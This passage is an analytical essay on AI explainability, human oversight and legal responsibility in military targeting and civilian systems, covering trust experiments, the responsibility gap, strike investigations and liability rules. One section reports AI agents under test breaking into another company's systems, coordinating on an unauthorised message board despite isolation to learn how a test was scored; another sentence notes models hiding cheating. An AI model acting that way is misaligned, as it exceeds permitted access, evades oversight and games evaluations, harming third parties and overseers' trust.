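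Researchers also disagree about which explanations mislead people most. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment in which people predicting incomes tended to rely too much on a mistaken AI when it listed the important features. In another experiment, on stock trading, participants relied too much on a confident but mistaken AI when it showed similar examples, but did so less when it gave features or rules.

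When people get an explanation may matter more than its format. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) builds on earlier findings that people believe plausible explanations without checking them closely. The researchers gave people reasons to accept the AI's advice when their trust in it was low, and reasons to doubt it when their trust was high. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% among members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. An argument against the AI's answer is an unusual kind of explanation because it doesn't describe how the AI reached that answer, but it gives the person something to check.

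In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 online workers checked facts with an AI's help. Those who said they relied on the AI most tended to use its explanations, while those who relied on it less tended to use the underlying evidence. This doesn't show that evidence makes people more careful, because careful people may prefer it.

### Soldiers who distrust the machine

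Most of these studies focus on the risk that people will trust AI too much, but soldiers may trust it too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports an experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and asked participants whether they would approve strikes.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than AI. The gap was largest when a strike would harm many civilians, and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information. According to a reader's summary on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the second experiment added three pieces of source data to each recommendation. Those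 data are closer to evidence about the target than to an explanation of how the software worked.

According to the abstract, the added features also led to more thoughtful evaluation. But soldiers can be willing to approve a strike and still be wrong about it. When a recommendation is wrong, a display makes things worse if it leads soldiers to accept the recommendation as readily as they would a colleague's advice.

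Another of Schneier's readers wondered whether participants had been more careful because researchers were watching them. The reader contrasted the result with reports that Israeli operators approved some of Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) think those early reports were probably wrong. Shereshevsky himself urges caution about a single study.

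Kahn and colleagues ran a different test with 236 cadets from the West Point military academy. The cadets identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were less likely than 702 members of the public to trust the algorithm too much or too little. Their training may explain this, but people aren't randomly assigned to West Point, so the two groups could also differ in other ways. The cadets were also answering a survey for a little course credit, under much less pressure than officers face in a war.

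### Wood against Maoz

Wood thinks explanations are mainly useful to engineers who design a system or investigate its mistakes. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations during the mission, and a list drawn up beforehand of everything that might affect its behaviour would be too long to use. If a person supervises the weapon, a short explanation may leave out the detail that matters, and a full one may take too long to read. Puscas raises a similar problem with simple scores. An operator who sees "87% probability" that a target is legitimate still has to decide whether 87% is enough and what the other 13% means.

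Wood also fears that explainability could become a formality. Commanders might assume that anyone who can read the explanations can operate the system, or might move soldiers from one system to another without enough training on the new one.

The neuroscientist Uri Maoz (2026) calls human intervention in an AI war an illusion, because people do not fully understand how AI works internally. He makes this argument in *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra*, the Italian version of an April essay for MIT Technology Review. According to *measure what the machine does not what it means*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, Maoz describes an "intention gap" between what a system calculates and what its supervisor can understand before approving an attack. He calls for more research into how AI works internally.

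The reply supports that research but objects to talk of intentions, because a statistical model may have none. A naval officer who launches a cruise missile does not need to understand its guidance algorithm, only its performance, its limits and the rules for using it. The reply recommends that armies measure the error rate of each part of a targeting system. Its example is the strike on the school in Minab, which a preliminary American investigation found had relied on outdated intelligence. A program that compared the date of the intelligence with newer satellite pictures might have revealed the problem, but knowing what a network intended would not have.

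The evidence supports Wood's view of who benefits most from explanations. The pneumonia researchers and Anthropic's testers found important things before release, when they had time to investigate, while the gains for people making individual decisions were mostly small. There is less support for his fear that explanations create false confidence. The nurse-scheduling study suggests they can, but in the JAMA experiment the heatmaps neither protected clinicians from the biased model nor made them more likely to follow it.

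One of Wood's examples is also disputed. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Wood uses the case to argue that good teamwork between people and machines matters more than explanations, and quotes an account that blames a poor interface and overconfidence in the ship's combat system. Kahn and colleagues write that the system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. If so, the crew trusted the system too little, and the passengers might have survived if something had persuaded the crew to believe it.

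Maoz is right that human approval can be worth very little. Clinicians who could have overruled the biased model lost 11 points of accuracy by following it. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people miss more of a machine's mistakes when it is consistently accurate, so improving a system may make its supervisor less useful. But the Israeli soldiers did not simply approve whatever the AI proposed, and a supervisor who can see that a target is a school can reject it without knowing why the system selected it.

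Maoz's argument is stronger for agents that carry out long plans, because an officer who approves the first step may not know about the fifth. This is a practical problem whether or not the agent has intentions in a human sense. Asking the agent may not solve it, since some models hide their cheating. An independent record of what the agent has done and is about to do would help more.

Andrew Hill, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair, an Army officer, accept in *Alien Oracles* (2025) that commanders will often be unable to understand an AI's best plans, and they doubt that explanations will help. They propose that several separately developed AI systems check each other and alert a person when they disagree, much as artillery crews fire only when independent calculations agree. The proposal is sensible, but agreement would be weaker evidence than it is in artillery, because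 capable models tend to make the same mistakes.

A supervisor can usually do more with evidence about a target than with an account of how the software chose it. Suppose a system proposes striking a house because a suspected fighter lives there, and an officer has two minutes to review the proposal. A paragraph about patterns in the suspect's phone calls gives the officer little to check in that time. If the screen also shows that the last confirmed sighting of him was five months ago and that a family has since moved in, the officer can stop the strike without knowing how the system works.

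## Who answers for harm when no one can say why it happened?

An officer who checks the evidence behind a proposed strike will catch some mistakes but miss others. When one of those mistakes kills a family, the survivors want to know who is responsible, and hearing that a network flagged the house does not help them much. Some philosophers think that perhaps nobody can fairly be blamed in such a case. One of them concludes that armies should not use such machines at all, however rarely they make mistakes.

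### From a slow lift to a war crime

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with how people divide blame for ordinary products. If someone burns down his house with a candle he was using normally, he is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Buyers know what a candle will do, or can read it in a manual, so they control the product and answer for it as long as it behaves as expected.

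Matthias argues that makers and users lose control of a machine when it learns in use. By control he means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. One of his examples is a lift in an office tower that keeps adapting to its passengers' movements. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented the delay. The delay was not a defect in the usual sense either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias also thinks that knowing 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not help decide who should answer for this one.

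He uses the term "responsibility gap" for these cases, in which nobody had enough control to be fairly blamed. He thinks society cannot do without learning machines and does not want to ban them, but he wants a moral and legal way to deal with the gap.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) reaches a stricter conclusion about autonomous weapons, which is that no one can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they do. Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers whether the designers, the commander or the machine could be held responsible instead. Blaming the designers is unfair because they built the aircraft to make its own choices. The commander accepted a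 risk by sending it but did not choose these victims, and the more freely the machine acts, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer, and then it would deserve as much protection as the soldiers it replaced.

Sparrow holds that in a just war someone must be able to answer for every death. He says an army that kills people when nobody can answer for their deaths treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. He accepts that accidents happen, but thinks it is wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the people it kills. Dear's baselining could not overcome this objection, because the objection would apply even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than any soldier.

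However, Sparrow's example involves a machine with something like its own aims. He says that weapons which only find their way to a target after launch raise no new ethical questions. A drone whose network mistakes a van for a military truck is much closer to those weapons than to an aircraft that decides prisoners are too great a burden. Matthias's argument requires only that a machine's maker and user cannot predict its behavior, so it poses the more serious problem for present systems. It applies most clearly to machines that keep learning in use, which most deployed systems do not. The maker of a network that stops learning before release can at least test the exact version that customers will run.

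### A van with its lights off

Ayeza Areej warned in Homeland Security Newswire that certification may mean less as a weapon learns. Areej also describes a case that armies could soon face, in which an adaptive weapon attacks a civilian vehicle after learning from new battlefield data. Areej thinks it could be difficult to decide who is responsible among the commander who authorised the weapon, the operator who activated it, the developer who designed it, the engineers who trained it and the authority that certified it.

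We can add a few invented details to ask what each of them knew. Suppose the weapon patrols a road at night. For two weeks, nearly every vehicle driving without headlights has been an enemy supply truck, and the weapon has learned to treat unlit vehicles as military. A family then drives out of a village with their headlights off because they are afraid of drones, and the weapon kills them.

The operator had switched the weapon on an hour earlier and could not see that it had changed. Unless there was a warning, or time to call off the attack, the operator did almost nothing wrong. The engineers knew how the weapon behaved on delivery, but it learned about headlights later, from data they never saw. They could have trained it with more examples of civilians travelling at night if anyone had told them that families flee after dark.

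The developer has more to answer for. Any specialist could have predicted that a network might learn something false from two weeks of one-sided examples, though nobody at the company could have predicted the rule about headlights. The developer could have prevented the weapon's learning from changing what counted as a target. The certifying authority approved the weapon as it was on the day of the test. If it set no limit on how long the weapon could learn before another check, it also approved later versions that nobody had tested.

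The commander knew, or could easily have found out, that the weapon was learning and that civilians lived along the road. Without knowing anything about headlights, the commander could have saved the family by barring the weapon from the road after dark or restoring its original version every morning.

In this version of the case, at least three of the five parties made a decision open to reasonable criticism. A true responsibility gap would arise only if all five had taken every reasonable precaution. That could happen, but more often, several people probably each do slightly too little.

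Such cases are difficult for courts. Suppose each of the five left out a check that would have caught this fault 40% of the time, independently of the others. Together the checks would have caught it 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, of the time. Courts commonly ask whether the harm would, more likely than not, have been avoided if the defendant had acted properly. Each check alone would probably have missed the fault, so if a court applied that test to each of the five separately, all of them would escape liability. An army can avoid this by making one named person answer for the whole weapon.

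### Who decided to use it?

Dear told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that when a soldier does something wrong, the army asks whether it chose the right person and why nobody noticed a problem sooner. He would audit a commander's checks on a machine's training data, limits and orders in the same way. He thought armies needed to apply their existing framework more rigorously rather than adopt a new one.

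This moves the inquiry from the machine's act, which may be impossible to explain, to a person's decision, which can usually be explained. Negligence law often works in a similar way. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The explosion was unforeseeable, but Britain's highest court ruled that it was enough to foresee that a child might burn himself on a lamp. Likewise, a commander does not have to foresee the rule about headlights, only that a weapon that keeps learning may start attacking civilians. Matthias asks whether anyone could have predicted the machine's *specific* behaviour, which is a stricter test than responsibility usually requires.

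Dear's audit does not cover every case, though. He told the committee that if the commander made all the right checks, "there is then a decision around accountability", but he did not say what that decision should be.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept, in advance, "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. The victims' relatives would then know whom to hold responsible, and that person would have a strong reason to be careful. But agreeing to take the blame is different from deserving it. A general who resigns over a fault that no one could have found is perhaps making amends on the army's behalf, but Sparrow might reasonably object that the relatives still do not know who decided to kill their family.

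In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke instead proposes sharing responsibility among the members of the military chain of command. This suits the van case, where several people had some control. The chair of a United Nations expert group took a similar position in an April 2026 summary, which, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, calls for autonomous weapons to operate under "a responsible chain of command and control". However, sharing responsibility can also dilute it, as the five missing checks show.

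Other philosophers deny that Sparrow has found a gap. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* calls it incoherent to suppose that a weapon makes genuine decisions but cannot be responsible for them. If the aircraft really decided to kill the prisoners, it is to blame, and if it did not, the people who built and sent it made the decision. This is a good reply to the example of the prisoners but a weaker reply to Matthias, since a lift can be unpredictable without deciding anything.

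*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. People already accept some losses for which nobody is to blame. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm, and it falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost. But an army that chooses to field a weapon gains from the choice while other people bear much of the risk. A blameless accident therefore seems acceptable only if such accidents are rare, the victims receive compensation, and the army had no safer way of doing the job.

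### The operator as crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries more that people will blame the wrong person than that they will blame no one. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator, however, protects the technology and its designers.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots made serious mistakes and stalled the aircraft. But the aircraft gave them confusing signals, and they had little practice at flying by hand at that height because the autopilot normally did it.

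In the van case, the operator would be the obvious scapegoat because the operator's name is in the log. Decision-support systems create the same danger. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran in 2026, said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. If an officer has a minute to approve a target and no way to check it, this policy makes the officer answer for a mistake that was almost unavoidable because of what someone else did.

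Elke Schwarz told Arab News that AI does not change who is responsible for mistakes but makes people *feel* less responsible, which may make them more willing to use force. Her worry and Elish's could both come true in the same strike if everyone assumes beforehand that someone else, or the software, has checked the target, and the most junior person involved takes the blame afterwards.

### Records and explanations

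To decide whether the junior officer deserves the blame, an investigator needs to know what was on the screen, how long the officer had to decide, and who set the pace. The investigator can get these facts from records without knowing why the network labelled the van as military.

Good records can also make up for a missing explanation. Suppose the army had saved a copy of the weapon's software every night, along with its sensor data. Engineers could run the recording of the family's van through each copy. If the copy from 1 March held fire and the copy from 14 March attacked, something the weapon learned between those dates led it to attack. The investigator could then ask who let it learn for two weeks without a check. Without these copies, even a perfect method of explaining networks would be of little use, because nobody would have the version that attacked the van.

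Armed forces do not always keep such records. Hehir's claim that the US military could not tell whether AI had played a part in deadly strikes in Iraq traces back to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an Airwars investigation conducted jointly with The Independent. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres from a parked car. Later that month, the chief technology officer of US Central Command told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to identify the targets.

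Airwars asked whether AI had caused the error. A military spokesperson first answered that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point", then added that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described. The two answers are hard to reconcile. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm, writes that they have not examined the technology used to choose targets. It seems likely that nobody recorded what part AI played, if any, or at least not where investigators would find it. Whether AI chose the car therefore remains unknown.

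Investigators might have needed only a label showing which intelligence AI had generated. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran Project Maven, said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard notice to attach to AI-generated intelligence. An army could keep such a notice in the target's file until after the strike. Central Command could say less about the role of AI in its own strike than Ukrainian commanders learned from the wreckage of a Russian drone that killed three civilians in July 2026. They concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous because it carried a computer chip and cameras but apparently no antenna, as Areej reports.

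### What is known about Minab

The strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 killed more than 150 people, most of them children. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former American officials. The military's main targeting database still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. An analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to that database. Satellite pictures from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch.

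Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System and had expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and said nothing showed its software was at fault. Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly added a function that looks for such inconsistencies. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site.

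The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not show AI chose the school by itself. Bloomberg's findings are also consistent with Albergotti's earlier account, in which sources blamed people. If staff assumed, without checking, that software would catch old data, that was a human mistake.

The Pentagon has still not published its own findings, including its account of AI's role. Members of Congress say an officer submitted a first version of the report in April, according to Egypt Independent. The Straits Times reported in October, in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, that officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. O'Connor (2026) noted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the findings were still unreleased on 26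 November.

Minab therefore does not look like the kind of gap Matthias described, because people could have known that the building was a school, and some did. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime there. The mission did not need to explain any network to reach that finding. The people who hold the files still have not given the public an account. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticizes the lack of any American rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave harm to civilians.

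This also affects whether the next school is safer. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such deaths often came from false assumptions nobody had challenged. He thinks an army that doesn't assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations can't tell whether the tools make things better or worse.

### Paying without explaining

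A court can make someone pay for harm without finding out why it happened. In many countries, the keeper of a tiger has to compensate anyone it injures, however strong the cage was and whatever provoked the animal. Under this rule, called strict liability, the victim has to prove that the defendant's animal, product or activity caused the injury, but not that the defendant was careless.

Strict liability also gives companies a reason to find faults that outsiders cannot understand. Suppose a firm's delivery robots save it €2 million a year but cause €3 million in injuries. If victims can prove carelessness in only one case in five, the firm pays €600,000 and keeps using the robots. If it has to pay for every injury, it loses €1 million a year until it makes them safer or withdraws them.

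The European Union's new Product Liability Directive takes a similar approach. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Claimants do not have to prove carelessness, but they normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which could be impossible with an opaque system. The directive therefore lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they must presume a defect if it fails to comply. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The court must then presume it, and the manufacturer has to disprove it. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

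Matthias imagined a robot dog that teaches itself to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a child. He wondered whether anyone could justly be held responsible. Under the directive, the manufacturer could not escape liability just because the robot learned to gallop after the sale. The preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it does.

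The law still leaves some victims without a remedy. The owner of the late executive's company would get nothing, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses. A patient whose tumour an AI system missed may struggle to show that earlier treatment would have helped. A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. Makers of opaque systems will probably try this defence. Courts would weaken the directive considerably if they accepted that a fault was undiscoverable just because nobody can interpret the network, since testing might have revealed the fault.

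The families of people who die in air strikes have much less protection. American law bars claims against the government over combat operations and over injuries in foreign countries. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court also shielded military contractors from many claims over faulty designs that the government had approved. These rules would block claims by al-Rawi's family even if engineers could explain every step that led to the strike. His brother told Airwars that the US military sent a letter of condolence but no money.

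A state could compensate the family of every civilian its army kills by mistake, whatever the cause. That would help the families and give the army a financial reason to prevent errors. It would not satisfy Sparrow, who thinks the relatives also deserve to have someone answer for the death.

### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The courts have not yet decided the case.

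METR, the evaluator that studied whether models' written reasoning mentions hints, investigated the incident and reported in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

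METR could therefore reconstruct a good deal about what the agents did and how they cooperated. Their motive is less certain, because the reasons a model gives for its actions are not always the ones that caused them. The findings also don't explain how training produced agents that would attack another company's computers to learn about a test.

California's allegation does not depend on such an explanation. As with the lamps around the manhole, the state can argue that OpenAI should have foreseen this general kind of harm, even if nobody could have predicted the message board. The number of agents also matters less than it would with people, because a prosecutor would have to show what each of 700 human hackers did, whereas a single company ran all these agents and chose the test conditions.

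OpenAI could reply that its precautions seemed reasonable before anything like this had happened, and a court might agree. But OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and a developer whose agents do something similar next year will find it much harder to argue that nobody could have expected it.

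## What should be required before use?

California could sue OpenAI only after the company's agents had broken into another firm. Many people who distrust opaque systems want deployers to prove more before any harm occurs.

### Who has to prove what

Societies can allow most machines after fairly light checks because people are good at learning from accidents. If a crane collapses, engineers find the cracked bolt, other building sites check theirs, and the firm that skipped an inspection pays damages. This works less well for an opaque system. Engineers may never find the cause, the repair may fail, as Waymo's did, and every copy has the same fault until a repair works. If safeguards after an accident are weak, those required before use have to be stronger. It also seems fair to ask the deployer to provide them, since the deployer chose the system, gains from it, and has test records that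 the people at risk never see.

The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose a weapon has completed 50 trials without an error, and its army would accept an error rate of 1%. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. These trials can't show that the weapon is too dangerous or that it is safe enough, so the army uses it if the burden of proof is on critics and keeps it in storage if the burden is on the army.

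London would reply that refusing a system also harms people, such as the patients whose tumours it would have found. This is a good reason to vary the burden. It should be lighter when people already do the job badly and a failure would be easy to notice, and heavier when a failure could kill people who had no say in the system's use.

A regulator could ask the deployer for an explanation of how the system works, evidence of how well it performs, or a named party who will take responsibility for it. A system can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. The five-metre rule for spotting vehicles is easy to explain but unreliable near a town, while an opaque network can be reliable even though it is hard to explain. A general who accepts "blank check" responsibility for a weapon meets the third condition but provides no evidence that the weapon works.

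These requirements also protect against different problems. An explanation can reveal a fault that testing misses because the test data share it, as in the asthma and pneumonia case, or help someone challenge a decision. Test results show how often the system fails under the conditions tested. A party named as responsible has a reason to look for faults that no one else is looking for.

Three of the main rules and proposals concern weapons: the ICRC's proposed treaty, the weapons review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires, and US Directive 3000.09. The other three are European and mostly civilian: the EU's AI Act, a 2025 court ruling on automated credit checks, and guidance on machine learning in aviation.

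| | Explanation | Evidence of performance | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC proposal | Of the weapon's effects | Enough to predict those effects | The people who use the weapon |
| Weapons review | Not mentioned | Left to each state | The state |
| Directive 3000.09 | Of technology and data, by "relevant personnel" | Realistic tests | Senior officials who approve the weapon, and commanders |
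| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Enough to interpret outputs, and the main elements of some decisions | Tested and declared accuracy | The provider and the deployer |
| EU credit ruling | To the person affected | Not covered | The company responsible for the data |
| EU aviation guidance | To engineers and users | Tests across stated conditions | The company seeking approval |

### Rules for weapons

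*Autonomous weapons* sets out the ICRC's May 2021 recommendation that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The proposed ban concerns a weapon's effects, meaning whom and what it hits, so a landmine would fail the test even though its mechanism is simple. An opaque interceptor that fires only at missiles over empty sea might pass, because its crew can predict what it will hit. The ICRC's later legal paper seems stricter, since it applies similar wording to the weapon's output.

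The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to place strict limits on all others. These include limits on the kind of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, none of which requires an explanation of the software. This proposal to states is not binding.

Article 36 requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon they develop or acquire in some or all circumstances. The article does not prescribe any tests, and a state can keep its conclusions secret. Boothby, writing for the Lieber Institute, points out that the reviewer normally considers only the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon. A recognition system approved for open desert therefore needs further legal advice before an army uses it in a town. He adds that commanders may assume that a weapon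 issued to them is lawful within its stated limits. The reviewer may therefore be the last person required to consider the risks of using a network that nobody understands.

The United States has not joined the protocol, but it still reviews its weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, includes all three conditions. Designers must use technologies and data sources that are "explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that suits the possible consequences of a mistake. An engineer who can describe the training data and the network's design may well meet this requirement. The directive does not require anyone to explain individual decisions, such as why a drone labelled a particular van a truck.

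Its requirements for evidence are more specific. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request the operator's input. Before fielding, developers must also show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three before fielding, and they must approve it again if its algorithms or targets change substantially.

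The senior review has large exceptions. It does not apply to supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles, or to weapons that attack only targets chosen by an operator. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, objects that people still apply the directive to the drone or missile and overlook the software that directs them. The paper would include any program that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Even this definition would leave out the Maven Smart System as long as officers approve its suggestions, however little time they have to check them.

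In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, but no revised text appeared to be public by early December. The memorandum says military AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and requires testing, but it does not mention explanation. It holds commanders accountable, but in a passage about free speech, privacy and civil liberties rather than mistaken strikes. If the new directive follows the memorandum closely, the phrase about "relevant personnel" may disappear.

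### Does anyone enforce them?

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but the office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

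Independent testers are also stretched. The Pentagon office that checks whether new weapons work before troops receive them was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes in February, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

For systems that defend against drones, the department has shifted the burden of proof to officials who want to wait. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September that requires any official who refuses a request to use one of these systems to sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. Under the order, officials should grant temporary approval when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, and lawyers should finish their reviews of these weapons within 10 days of getting the information they need.

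That is defensible for a base that expects a drone attack, where waiting can get people killed and the target is a machine. It would be much harder to defend for a weapon that attacks vehicles on a public road. The Pentagon promises that "evidence will decide outcomes" in its wider programme for autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. But the evidence it lists includes performance in combat, which nobody can measure before use.

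### European rules for loans and aircraft

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets credit. Users must be able to interpret the system's output, and the instructions must include how accurate it is and when it is likely to fail. The people who oversee it must understand its limits, know about automation bias and be able to stop it. A person seriously harmed by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act exempts systems built only for military purposes.

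A company could meet most of these duties with an opaque model, because they cover what users need to know and do not require anyone to trace the network's calculations. For most listed uses, the provider checks its own compliance. Companies do not have to comply yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

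An older law already gives some people a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to learn, in a form they could understand, which procedure and principles had actually been applied to their data. Sending them the algorithm would not be enough, but telling them how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

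A company doesn't need to understand its model to tell a customer what would have changed a decision. For example, it can run the customer's details again with an income €200 a month higher and see whether the decision changes. This would help a customer who was refused a loan without a reason learn what they could do about it. But many changes might reverse the same decision, and the company chooses which to mention. It could tell a man that a higher income would have helped and leave out that a different postcode would have helped too.

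The court also dealt with trade secrets, the problem in Eric Loomis's case. A company that wants to keep details from a customer has to show them to a regulator or a court, which decides what the customer may see. The right to such an explanation applies after a decision, but a lender that cannot produce one should not start using the system.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has gone furthest in specifying what evidence could make up for a missing explanation. Its 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, but not systems that keep learning in service. Since developers can hardly list everything a neural network must do, the agency asks them to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training and test data cover those conditions, and keep the test data separate from the training data.

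The guidance distinguishes between explanations for engineers and investigators, who have time to study them, and explanations for pilots and controllers, who may have only seconds. It also allows that some opacity may remain, in which case the developer can reduce the danger in another way, such as by having a conventional program monitor the network and take over if it leaves its permitted limits. In November 2025 the agency proposed a more formal version. This seems the most sensible of the existing approaches, because a developer who cannot fully explain a system must meet another specific requirement instead.

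### Boothby's scale from zero to ten

Boothby proposes something similar for armed forces. Each state, or group of states, would set a minimum level of trustworthiness for each use of AI. Testers would measure each system against that level, and the weapons reviewer would reject any that fell short. Boothby thinks a decision to go to war or use a nuclear weapon might require a ten on a scale from zero to ten, and any other use of force would probably need a high or very high score. He does not say how to calculate the scores.

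One method would be to start from the harm a state is prepared to risk. Suppose it accepts at most one wrongful death per 1,000 uses. If a failure would kill *d* people, the failure rate can be no higher than 1/(1,000 × *d*). The rule of three then gives how many trials the system must complete without a failure. The numbers of deaths in the table are invented.

| Use | Deaths if it fails | Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed |
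|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking one vehicle | 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Attacking a building | 50 | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Launching a nuclear weapon | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

An army could run 6,000 realistic trials, perhaps partly with recorded video. Nobody could run 3 billion realistic trials of a decision to start a nuclear war, and even 3 billion without a failure would not justify a ten, because some failure rate would still be possible. In practice, requiring a ten amounts to a ban. The better reason for a ban is that nobody could correct the mistake or learn from it in time. The machine's imperfection is not a good enough reason, because people would not score ten either, as the false alarm that Petrov faced suggests. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

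Boothby also wants to measure how opaque each system is, but opacity is difficult to combine with reliability in one score. Suppose an opaque mine detector gets 9 for reliability and 2 for transparency, while a transparent one gets 6 and 8. Their averages are 5.5 and 7, so an army that used the average would choose the detector that misses more mines.

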